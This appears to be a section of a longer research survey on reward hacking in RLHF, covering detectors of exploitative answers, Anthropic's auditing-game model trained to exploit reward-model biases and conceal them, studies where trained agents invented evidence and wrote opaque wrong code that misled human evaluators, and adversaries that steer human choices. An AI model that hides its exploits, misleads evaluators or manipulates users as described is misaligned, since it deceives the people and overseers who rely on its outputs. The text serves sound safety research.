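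Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, take the agent's answers from before reinforcement learning as normal. Their reward model, InfoRM, squeezes each answer into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

X is the text, S is the vector, Y records which of two answers people preferred, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards the vector for predicting preferences. The second penalises it for keeping details of the text that don't help predict them, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

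To judge whether a new answer is unusual, they measure its distance from the average of the normal answers:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here s is the new answer's vector, μ is the average vector and Σ describes how much normal answers vary in each direction. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to a deviation in a direction where normal answers vary little. Suppose they typically vary by 1 unit in one direction and by 10 in another, independently. Then a deviation of 5 units counts as 5 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. If normal vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution, a standard statistical test gives the chance that a normal answer would lie at least as far out as the new one. The method flags an answer when that chance is below 1%.

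Across four language models and 15 sets of prompts, exploitative answers consistently lay far from the normal ones. During training, the share of flagged answers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues used that rise as a signal to stop training early. In tests with one model, this produced a better agent than the standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

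But GPT-4 decided which answers counted as exploitative, and it looked for three known faults that an ordinary reader would notice: severe repetition, excessive caution and wandering off the subject. The method also depends on the special reward model, because in a conventional one, unusual answers did not reliably turn out to be exploits. An answer can also be unusual because it is better than anything the agent wrote before. And an exploit can look normal. If the travel assistant hides a failed booking behind an ordinary itinerary, the result should fall among the honest itineraries.

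*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* uses a different standard of normal, the answers people preferred in the reward model's training data. An auditor model learns to tell the attacker's exploits from these preferred answers by their internal representations. The attacker is also rewarded for fooling the auditor, so the auditor keeps encountering new exploits.

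Some of the attacker's high-scoring answers may be good, so the researchers pick out likely exploits by computing (1 − C) × G for each answer. G is how far the answer's score exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C measures how closely the answer's direction of difference from the rejected answer, inside the reward model, matches the preferred answer's. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the attacker's answer 4, so that G is 2. If C is 0.9, the result is 0.2, and the answer may simply be very good. If C is 0.25, the result is 1.5, and the researchers use the answer as a training example of an exploit, because it scores highly without resembling what people liked.

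The researchers then tested the auditor on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The exploits involved sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), padding and cheating on programming tests. The reward model gave the two groups almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, reading only the text, rated them 0.78 and 0.34 for genuineness, and the auditor rated them 0.89 and 0.21. So the internal representations contained information that the final score did not reflect and that GPT-4 partly missed.

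The auditor's accuracy is unclear. One table gives rates of 4% to 9% for both false positives and false negatives, but elsewhere the paper reports an average AUROC of 0.82. These can't describe the same test, because error rates that low would imply an AUROC of at least 0.85 on every task. The AUROC of 0.82 is safer to rely on. The auditor also performed poorly on kinds of exploit it hadn't been trained on. Training on sycophancy helped it recognise padding, and vice versa, with an AUROC of about 0.76. Transfer between either of those and cheating on programming tests was weaker, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62, which is not much better than guessing.

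Using preferred answers as the standard builds people's mistakes into the detector. If people preferred the itinerary that hid the failed booking, it becomes an example of genuine quality. The researchers reduce this risk by checking preferred answers against task-specific measurements, but these aren't available for every task. They acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need other methods. Representation-based detectors are therefore promising for model-specific errors but of little use against errors the model shares with people.

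Developers have no comparable way to read a live judge. They can ask a person why an answer seemed good, but a person misled by the answer will give the reasons that misled them. Developers can still examine the agent. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations (2026)* tests a detector that reads the agent's internal representations while it writes. The detector needs no access to the judge, so in principle it could work equally well for an agent that people had rated.

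### An agent trained to hide its exploits

In a 2025 auditing game, Anthropic tested how well investigators can find an exploit by studying the agent alone. Four teams examined a language model without knowing what objective its makers had trained into it. According to *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing methods, three of the four teams found that the model was exploiting reward models.

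In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic built the model and how they made a similar one from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. Training began with synthetic documents about 52 invented biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Next, the model learned to act on most of these biases. The replica also acted on the few left out of this stage, so it had learned more than a list of habits. Finally, the researchers trained it not to admit what it was doing, using conversations in which a questioner pressed it to confess.

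*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that outside reviewers can't recognise these exploits from the outputs alone, because the biases are fictional. A reviewer might wonder why a savoury recipe calls for chocolate, but no real reward model has that preference, so the reviewer has no judge to trace it to or replay.

Two of the methods tried on Anthropic's original model bypassed its training by taking it out of its usual role. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a third-person passage about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Those rates are low, but an investigator can draw thousands of samples and may need only a few good clues. On the replica, both methods worked before the concealment training but almost never worked afterwards. Automated questioning also failed, even when the questioner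 already knew the secret.

Sheshadri and colleagues had more success when they examined the replica's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of separate features, and looked at the 20 that were most active at the start of the assistant's replies. One was active at just the points where the model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimal places, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the invented documents. However, the same feature responded to chemistry and machine learning in the original Llama model, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. They say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

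*Diff Mining* (2026) uses a more direct method, comparing the probabilities a model assigns to words before and after fine-tuning. For the auditing-game model, the words that stood out included "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "chocolate", each from one of the planted biases, and "AI", which points to their common theme. The comparison requires the earlier version of the model, which a developer will normally have but an outside auditor may not.

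These results may somewhat overstate how well the methods work. The model was trained on documents that explained its habits as the preferences of reward models, so an investigator could find a single explanation connecting them. An agent that learned to say "feel free to ask" simply from its rewards might have no such connection between its habits.

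## Outputs that satisfied a reward model, shown to human evaluators

When detectors fail, a developer can still show an agent's work to people who weren't involved in training it. The strength of their approval as evidence depends on what the agent learned from. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant explained why in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*.

### Approval as evidence

In one thought experiment, a system designs the public transport network for a new city. Its developers first run it in isolation on data about an invented city, then on more outlandish data to see whether it still works. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other evidence. The developers have to decide whether that is enough to justify running the system on the real city's data and building what it proposes.

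The answer depends on the difference between what people want on reflection and what they approve of with limited time and information. If the system learned about transport without learning what people approve of, it had no way to aim at impressing its inspectors, so a design that impresses them is probably good. If it instead learned to satisfy a model of human approval, its designs will still be good in many ways, because people usually approve of good designs. But wherever the design people approve of differs from the better design, training will have favoured the one they approve of. The inspectors won't notice, because they apply the same judgement that the system learned to satisfy.

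Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. If a student studies the subject, their score reflects their knowledge fairly well. If they study only past papers, the score reflects their skill at passing that exam, and the higher it goes, the less likely it is to reflect what they know. The past papers correspond to the model of human approval, and the exam to the inspection.

Suppose one design in ten is good, and inspectors approve every good design and 5% of bad ones. If a system that knows nothing about approval produces 1,000 designs, the inspectors approve 100 good ones and 45 bad ones. Their approval is very informative, since it raises the chance that a design is good from 10% to 69%.

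Now suppose the developers have a reward model that makes exactly the same judgements as the inspectors, and they pass on only the designs it accepts. The inspectors approve all 145, and each design still has a 69% chance of being good, just as it did before the inspection. Training can do more damage than filtering, because the system can learn to make bad designs look good. If it does this for half of its 900 bad designs, the inspectors approve those 450 along with the 100 good ones, and only 18% of approved designs are good.

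Model-specific errors are much less of a problem. Suppose the reward model makes the inspectors' mistakes but also overrates symmetrical maps, so it accepts another 180 bad designs, including some that send trains through a lake. Only 31% of the 325 designs it now accepts are good. The inspectors reject all 180 of the additional designs, which brings the share of good designs back up to 69%. So the argument applies almost entirely to shared errors. When developers fix a model-specific error, they remove an exploit that people would have caught anyway, and people would miss a larger share of the exploits that remain.

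The argument is not a reason to prefer live judges either. An agent trained directly on people's reactions also learns what people approve of, so a new group of people is no more independent a check on that agent than on one trained against an accurate reward model. A mild version of the problem arises even with a system that has learned nothing about people, because developers who repeatedly reject flawed designs and adjust the system gradually select for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this less worrying because it involves far fewer rounds of selection than training does.

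A small experiment on mathematical reasoning shows how far quality can fall while a judge's scores barely move. A weak language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a scorer built from a weak model picked the best of n. As n grew, the share of picked solutions with the right answer often rose at first and then fell. The experimenter then tried a sabotaged scorer that slightly favoured solutions a stronger model considered bad:

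score = (1 − ε) × weak model's rating − ε × strong model's rating

Suppose ε is 0.1. A solution that the weak model rates 0.80 and the strong model rates 0.90 scores 0.63. A solution that they rate 0.79 and 0.10 scores about 0.70, so it is selected even though it is probably wrong and the weak model rates it only 0.01 lower. In the experiment, small values of ε reduced correctness a lot before the weak model's ratings fell. The setup was artificial, since reward models are rarely adversarial and picking among finished solutions differs from training. But it shows that quality can fall a lot while a reward model's ratings stay steady.

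### Whether developers can do without a model of people

The obvious remedy is to build systems that don't model people at all. *Thoughts on Human Models* calls for more research on this but explains why it is hard. People's preferences are the main source of information about what a useful system should do, and developers who try to write a goal down explicitly usually leave out things they care about. A transport network is for people, so even describing the task involves some description of them. Puzzles also contain some information about their designers.

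Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, raised another objection in a debate with Garrabrant that Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. He argued that an agent could be much safer if people judged its reasoning as well as its results. But an agent that learns from such feedback will learn about the people who give it, so a developer who avoids all modelling of people also gives up this kind of oversight. Shah thought success was much less likely with very little modelling of people.

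By then, Garrabrant had reformulated the worry as being that somebody examining a system's internals might be unable to tell whether it was merely modeling people or manipulating them, rather than that a system that models people might spontaneously start manipulating them. Garrabrant thought that with twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but saw no hope of distinguishing one that is trying to manipulate people from one that is using its knowledge of them legitimately. Shah was more optimistic about oversight in general but agreed that it gets harder as the task gets closer to manipulation.

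The two agreed that the task matters a great deal. Feedback based only on results can be largely independent of people when something like a test suite or an exact calculation determines the result. Developers can therefore avoid much of the problem in physics or engineering, but not in travel advice, where the result they want is a satisfied traveller.

### Which errors people share

The more of a reward model's errors people share, the less protection human inspection offers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this overlap by giving the same pairs of answers to reward models and to people. They used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and took the majority view.

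The four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, but the rate varied widely by feature. It was more than 50% for jargon and vagueness and only about 15% for list formatting. An agent that uses jargon to score well with a reward model would therefore often fail to impress a reader, while one that turns everything into a list would usually do well with both. Lists can be easier to read, so this shared preference is an error only when an informed reader would have been better off with prose. All four models had the same training data, so the exact figures may not apply to other reward models.

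A mistake that looks specific to reward models may have begun as a slight human preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of the reward models' training data and found that when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features on average (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), but a strong reward model clearly favoured them (+0.36).

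People's preference for longer answers is fairly weak. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that people favour longer and more agreeable answers and that reward models pick up both tendencies. It reports that a language model following a principle of preferring the longer answer matched about 57% of people's choices in two large collections. Padding may therefore keep raising a reward model's score after it stops appealing to readers. If so, some exploits should become easier for people to notice as training pushes them further. This wouldn't help people notice a false answer that becomes more convincing.

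### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether agents trained against imperfect reward signals also mislead people. They chose two tasks whose correct results they could establish separately. In the first, the agent chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Several people with no time limit had already determined the right answer. In the second, the agent wrote a program, and an average of 34 tests determined whether it worked.

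The researchers used two reward models for the story questions. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two language models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

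This crude rule imitated a human judge surprisingly well. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, not far below the 0.63 between one person and another. The full set of tests correlated with people's verdicts at 0.49. The rule therefore predicted people's approval better than actual correctness did, which is the situation that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

The team then recruited people who had taken no part in the training to judge outputs from before and after it, without telling them which was which. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The team paid more for correct judgements and had already dismissed applicants who blindly agreed with the agent's arguments.

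Training raised approval in all three settings but barely changed correctness. The first column of figures below covers only questions the agent got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the number of wrong answers can't explain the rise.

| Task and reward signal | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | All mistaken judgements | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
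| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

With the reward model for this task, the evaluators were wrong more often than they would have been by guessing at random. They used the full three minutes on stories both before and after the model's training, and on programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after training, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049 for the change in individual error rates.

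The agent had invented evidence for wrong answers even before training, but people often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. Sometimes the agent began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more persuasive. In one case, the agent made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

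The trained agent's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators therefore relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one comparison, a program from before training passed 58.1% of the full test suite and one from after training passed 32.6%. Evaluators found a missing condition in the first program by reading it, but the second passed all three tests they wrote for it.

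As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained agents with rewards only for correct answers and fully working programs. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less. So reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make wrong answers this convincing, and the imperfect reward signal was an important part of the cause.

This is simulator exploitation rather than manipulation of live judges, because the evaluators' reactions never served as a reward, but the outputs also misled human evaluators. A developer who checked the agent by showing its outputs to new evaluators under similar time limits would have seen approval rise and might have concluded that training had succeeded. Only the reference answers and the full tests revealed the problem.

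The team also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal representations. An earlier probe detected flawed programs with an AUROC of 0.993 when they were written by a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It compared the model's internal activity when answering yes and no to a question such as whether it was a helpful AI, and used the difference as a sign of bad behaviour. Wen and colleagues replaced this comparison with a small neural network and tried many settings, but on their own agent the probe did little better than guessing, possibly because the sleeper agent had two distinct ways of behaving for the probe to tell apart. An agent that has drifted towards convincing but wrong programs may have no such division, and may not represent which of its programs are wrong.

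### The missing stories

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which later appeared on the ICLR 2026 blog track. They originally wanted to extend the experiment, so they began by rerunning the published code for the story questions with the general reward model. As in the original experiment, reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly.

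They also found that their trained agents chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Wen and colleagues hadn't known that the starting model they published chose B 88.5% of the time. Like the stock closings in the health answers, this pattern became visible only when someone counted.

The letters led Chandna and colleagues to the code that prepared the stories. It cut each one off after fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions. In 88.6% of training cases and 86.4% of validation cases, it judged that the shortened story no longer contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge of this because it could choose the right answer from the full story at least 92% of the time.

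The agent therefore usually had no way to work out the right answer. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the agent's argument. They couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, and could reward an argument only for sounding like the arguments people tend to approve, so the best the agent could do was to pick an answer and defend it well. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but the paper never discusses the omission and describes the setup as a standard pipeline.

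Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the agent and the reward model. They replaced the original agent, based on Llama 2, with one based on Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the agent reason before choosing an answer and gave the reward model new instructions, including a system for marking whether quotations really came from the story. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

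The separate effect of each change is less clear. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but again withheld the stories from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the stories explains most of the improvement. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. This conflicts with their summary, which attributes that pattern entirely to the missing text. The new model or the new instructions must have been enough to remove it, but the researchers lacked the computing budget to test these separately.

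Their criterion is also narrow, because it counts reward hacking only when accuracy falls. An agent whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance is still learning to score well without answering better, which is simulator exploitation as defined here.

A larger gap is that the follow-up didn't repeat the human study. Accuracy improved, but nobody has measured whether the remaining wrong answers are more convincing. Suppose people approved 46.7% of wrong answers before the corrected training and 70.2% after it, as in the original experiment. For every 100 questions, wrong answers would fall from 51 to 28, while wrongly approved answers would fall only from about 24 to 20. The agent would be much more useful, but a reader would be less likely to notice any given mistake.

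The criticism is weaker for programming. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the agent's programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense programs, which people find hard to check. But Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming agent and say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. They also do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

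### The original team's reply

Chandna and colleagues include a reply from the original team, who stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. They say that they deliberately designed flawed reward models to study the effects of flawed supervision, but never prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the agent to deceive people. They add that popular training software commonly shortens long texts, although the largest laboratories probably have the resources to avoid this. They withheld the story from the reward model for the task to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article.

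This last point has some merit, because a 5,000-token story takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed, and someone with three minutes can't read it properly. But the evaluators could at least look for a quotation in the passage, while the reward models had nothing to check it against. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the earlier research the team cites as a precedent gave its judges other help, such as a tool for checking quotations or a debate between two sides.

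The disagreement is mainly about how often this would happen in practice. The experiment doesn't establish that ordinary training makes agents this misleading, since a careful developer would try to give the agent enough of the story to answer the question. It is evidence that people can miss what a reward model missed, even for a different reason. The evaluators didn't have time to read the story, which the reward models didn't have. A developer who hopes that human reviewers will catch a reward model's errors should therefore consider both what information the reviewers will receive and what they will be able to check in the time they have.

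### Rerunning the programs, but not the people

Outsiders could investigate the training more easily than the human evaluation. Because the training used fixed reward models and the team had published its code, Chandna and colleagues could reproduce the suspicious behaviour, load the starting model and read exactly what each program received. They could then restore the stories and train again. This was slow and expensive, since each run with full stories took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, but it required no human evaluators.

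Researchers cannot repeat the human evaluation in the same way. To test whether full stories, a newer model or better instructions would make the agent less misleading, they would need new evaluators for each version, and differences between the groups could obscure the effect.

If live judges had supplied the reward without access to the stories, outsiders could still have discovered from the code that the text was missing and counted the letters in a log of the agent's answers. But to test whether the missing text had caused the problem, they would have had to repeat the training with live judges. Fixed reward models made the cause easier to investigate, even though the evaluators who read the outputs had often failed to notice anything wrong.

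## An adversary trained on a model of human choice, then tried on people

Researchers can measure how much of an exploit carries over from a fixed human model to people by trying it on both and comparing the effects on the same scale. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this with a simple game in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. People chose between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice, they saw a smiley face if they had won a cent and a sad face if they hadn't. Before each choice, a program called the adversary decided which squares would pay. It was trained to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

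In this game, choosing the target takes the place of a judge's approval, because nobody judges the quality of an answer. As with a judge, the adversary earns its reward from how somebody reacts and can succeed without offering that person anything better. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so a neutral schedule should lead people to choose the target about 50% of the time. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) devised the task and this rule for a competition, which they announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*.

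### Building the model and the adversary

The adversary needed far more practice than people could give it, so Dezfouli and colleagues first built a model of people. They took the records of 484 people who had played without an adversary and fitted a recurrent network, a program that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it. After each choice, the network takes in which square the person picked and whether it paid, updates its summary, and gives a probability for each square as the next choice. Fitting makes this quantity as small as possible:

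L = −Σ log p

Here p is the probability the network gave to the choice the person actually made, and the sum covers every choice by every person. A choice to which the network gave a probability of 80% adds 0.22 to the total, and one to which it gave 20% adds 1.61. The researchers kept the network small, with a summary only ten numbers long, because an adversary may push it into situations its data never covered, where its predictions could be poor.

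They then froze the network and trained the adversary against it with reinforcement learning. Before each choice, the adversary received the network's summary, its probability for each square, the round number and the number of rewards already assigned. It could assign a reward to both squares, one or neither, and it earned a point whenever the model chose the target. The researchers selected the best adversary by comparing 18 combinations of settings at nine stages of training, with 2,000 simulated games for each comparison, or 324,000 games in total before any person played.

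Finally, 157 new people played against the selected adversary. The frozen model, which had stood in for people during the adversary's training, no longer made any choices. It updated its summary with each person's choices, and the adversary used that summary to set the next rewards.

### How much of the effect carried over

The adversary steered the model to the target 76.4% of the time and people 70% of the time. Since 50% is neutral, the effect was 26.4 points on the model and 20 points on people, so about three quarters of it carried over to people.

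Those 20 points are roughly the shared error, and the other 6.4 are roughly the model-specific error. However, the people who played against the adversary came from a different group from those who supplied the data, and Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the drop.

As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with 1,000 artificial players that followed Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. They fitted a network to these players' choices and trained a second adversary against it. They also tested each adversary on the network used to train the other.

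| Adversary trained against | Tried on | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Model of people | The same model | 76.4% |
| Model of people | 157 people | 70% |
| Model of people | Model of Q-learners | 55.2% |
| Model of Q-learners | The same model | 73.8% |
| Model of Q-learners | Actual Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Model of Q-learners | Model of people | 58.1% |

Almost the whole effect carried over from the model of Q-learners to actual Q-learners, so practising on a learned imitation doesn't necessarily weaken an adversary's exploit. The effect could have weakened with people because the adversary was tested on a different group, or because people are harder to imitate than a formula.

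When Dezfouli and colleagues swapped the adversaries, most of the effect disappeared. Dan and Loewenstein had found the same in simulation. A reward schedule tuned to the right formula for a simulated player led it to choose the target 64% of the time, or 70% if the schedule could adapt to each choice. Schedules tuned to a different formula reached only 53% and 52%. Putting all the target's rewards first and all the other option's rewards last worked better than those, at 55%.

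Exploits can also carry over from programs to people much more weakly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* describes tiny changes to pictures, designed to make neural networks mislabel them. In one experiment, people gave the answer the changes favoured 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network choosing between two answers. If 50% is neutral for both, only about 6% of the effect carried over. Even this small effect may not be general. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with networks on such pictures fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for details such as the choice of images and possible answers. Much of the difference from the choice game is probably because these networks were trained to label pictures, whereas the model in the game was trained on people's own behaviour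 in it.

### Provoking errors and winning trust

Dezfouli and colleagues tried the same method on two other tasks. In one, people saw 350 shapes in quick succession and had to press a key for 90% of them and hold back for the other 10%. The adversary could choose when the rare shapes appeared but not how many there were, and it received no information about the person playing. The researchers fitted the model to 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, then tried the adversary on 139 others. These people made 11.7 errors on average, about 23% more than the 9.5 made by people who saw the shapes in random order. Both averages exclude anyone who made 32 or more errors, so they describe people who were paying reasonable attention.

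The remaining task was a game of trust over ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money and can pass some of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. The researchers fitted the model to the choices of 232 people who had received random repayments. They trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to leave both players with equal totals.

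The profit-seeking adversary played against 209 people and earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. The fair adversary played against 155 people and left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than random repayment did. If an investor passed on 10 units, the fair adversary typically sent back about a third of the resulting 30, which left each player with about 20. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than with the model. Successfully steering people isn't by itself evidence of harm, since the fair adversary did so to make earnings more equal.

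### Reading the adversary's tactics

Because the model was frozen and open to inspection, Dezfouli and colleagues could run the adversary against it and see the model's probability of choosing the target before every choice. A record of a real person's game contains the choices but not these probabilities.

In one simulated game, the adversary began by rewarding the target on every trial. Once the model had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square when the model was unlikely to pick it. These rewards counted towards the required 25 even though the model didn't collect them, so the researchers call this "burning" rewards. The adversary now rewarded the target only occasionally, to save rewards for later, but did so more often for a while if the model switched to the other square.

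In another game, the simulated player tended to return to the target immediately after trying the other square without success. The adversary put a reward on the other square in the next round, when the player was almost certain to miss it.

These tactics explain how the adversary beat the model, but the evidence that each one worked on people is indirect. The 70% figure measures the whole strategy, and some tactics may have exploited only the model's mistakes. A researcher could measure a tactic's effect on the model by blocking it and rerunning thousands of simulated games, but doing the same with people would require new participants for every version.

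### What participants could have noticed

Participants saw only whether the square they chose had paid, so they couldn't tell a burned reward from no reward. Dezfouli and colleagues don't report asking participants whether the game had seemed rigged, but results from the competition suggest that they would have had little reason to complain.

In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the winning entry, which they designed by hand on the theory that people like regularity, without a fitted model of people. The target gave a reward on every second choice, then every third, and so on up to every fifth, and the pattern stopped if the player tried the other square. It steered 262 people to the target 69.8% of the time, about the same as the trained adversary managed with its own participants.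 This sort of manipulation therefore doesn't require a fixed human model, though having one lets a program discover tactics that a designer would otherwise have to think of.

Those 262 people collected about 25 rewards each, which is what they would have got by choosing at random. The players who divided their choices most evenly collected 28 on average, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. So being steered cost a typical player about three cents, and players could not tell from their winnings that they were being steered.

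Their experience also seemed to justify their preference. About three quarters of the rewards they found were on the target. Together with their other averages, this implies that the target gave a reward roughly 27% of the times they chose it and the other square roughly 21%, although both had the same number of rewards. If asked why they preferred the target, they could have said that it gave rewards more often, which was true of what they had seen. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest that future studies ask people how much control they felt they had and whether they can reproduce the pattern. These questions could be more revealing than asking whether people are satisfied.

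Exploitation is easier to detect in the trust game because the investor sees every repayment. But the investor sees that the profit-seeking adversary's final repayment is zero only after the money is lost.

Anyone with the program's full log could have recognised the manipulation in the choice game at once, because the log would include the rewards that nobody collected. The person playing could not see this decisive evidence, as with the travel assistant that hid a failed booking.

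### An audit that looks for changed habits

Outsiders rarely have such a log. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues propose an audit that looks for steering in users' behaviour instead. They fitted even smaller recurrent networks, with summaries of four numbers, to people's choices in the two-option game and the task where people must sometimes hold back.

George and colleagues' method relies on fixed points, the steady values at which such a network's preference may settle when it repeatedly receives the same event, like choosing one option and winning nothing. They found that this value moved from −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 under an adversary. If these are log-odds, they correspond to choosing an option about 44% and 75% of the time. People under the adversary's influence plausibly stuck with an option even when it repeatedly gave no reward, which would fit the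 tactic of rewarding the target only occasionally.

To audit a real system, an investigator would fit a small network to each user's log, calculate the fixed point, and flag users whose value falls outside the normal range for people who aren't being steered. The method may also identify vulnerable people in advance, since a person's fixed point before any manipulation correlated at −0.60 with how far the adversary moved them. The 36% who resisted had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand.

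This is one of the few proposals for detecting manipulation of live people without relying on their complaints. But it needs a comparison group, and a platform that steers everyone may not have one. A shifted fixed point also doesn't show why somebody changed. One customer may keep ordering from a restaurant after two bad meals because an app has conditioned them to, and another because the previous twenty meals were excellent. Before relying on the audit, an investigator would need to know how often it flags people like the second customer.

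### Simulated customers and real ones

The model in the choice game was unusually faithful to human behaviour, partly because the game was so simple. Accurate predictions don't guarantee that fidelity. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind (2025)* examined Centaur, a large model of human choice, on a task in which one of two options is rewarded more often. When Centaur generated a whole series of choices itself, its behaviour didn't match people's, and some runs seemed to switch between the options at random. A model can predict well and simulate badly because the two tasks differ. If people repeated their previous choice 85% of the time, a model that always predicted repetition would be right 85% of the time, but when it generated its own choices it would never respond to a reward, so an adversary that practised on it would learn nothing useful about people.

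The gap is even larger for simulated users, which have to imitate whole conversations. Zhou and colleagues scored how closely simulated customers match real ones on an index from 0 to 100. The index combines six measures, which are the style of conversation, how customers share information, how they ask for clarification, how they react to errors, how often the agent succeeds, and how customers rate the agent. The best of the 31 simulators scored 76.0, while separate groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

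Real customers were terser and ruder than simulated ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. This made the agent's job easier, and it completed up to 77.8% of tasks with simulators, compared with 63.6% with people. Changing the simulator's instructions may not fix this. When the researchers used their findings to write a more realistic persona for GPT-5-mini, its index on a sample of tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

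The simulators inflated some ratings more than others. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale, but rated its task completion slightly lower than people did. An agent trained on such ratings would probably be rewarded too much for seeming human.

People's ratings aren't a perfect standard either. Of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check marked as failures, people rated 70.6% as successful. Some of these ratings were probably right, because the check accepts only one final state of the database. But a customer can also believe a refund has gone through when it hasn't, so the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the person or the check was wrong.

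*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 shopping tasks from the same benchmark. The study used three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many times out of five the agent had succeeded with a simulated user. For American participants, the agent's success rate differed from the simulated rate by an average of 15.1 percentage points across the levels. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times in five.

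Some of this gap may come from how the tasks were selected. A task with a true success rate of 30% will fail five times in a row about one time in six, so tasks selected for five failures would probably succeed more often on another attempt, even with the same simulated user. The average across all levels, which is less affected, was 50% by design with the simulated user and 45.2% with Americans.

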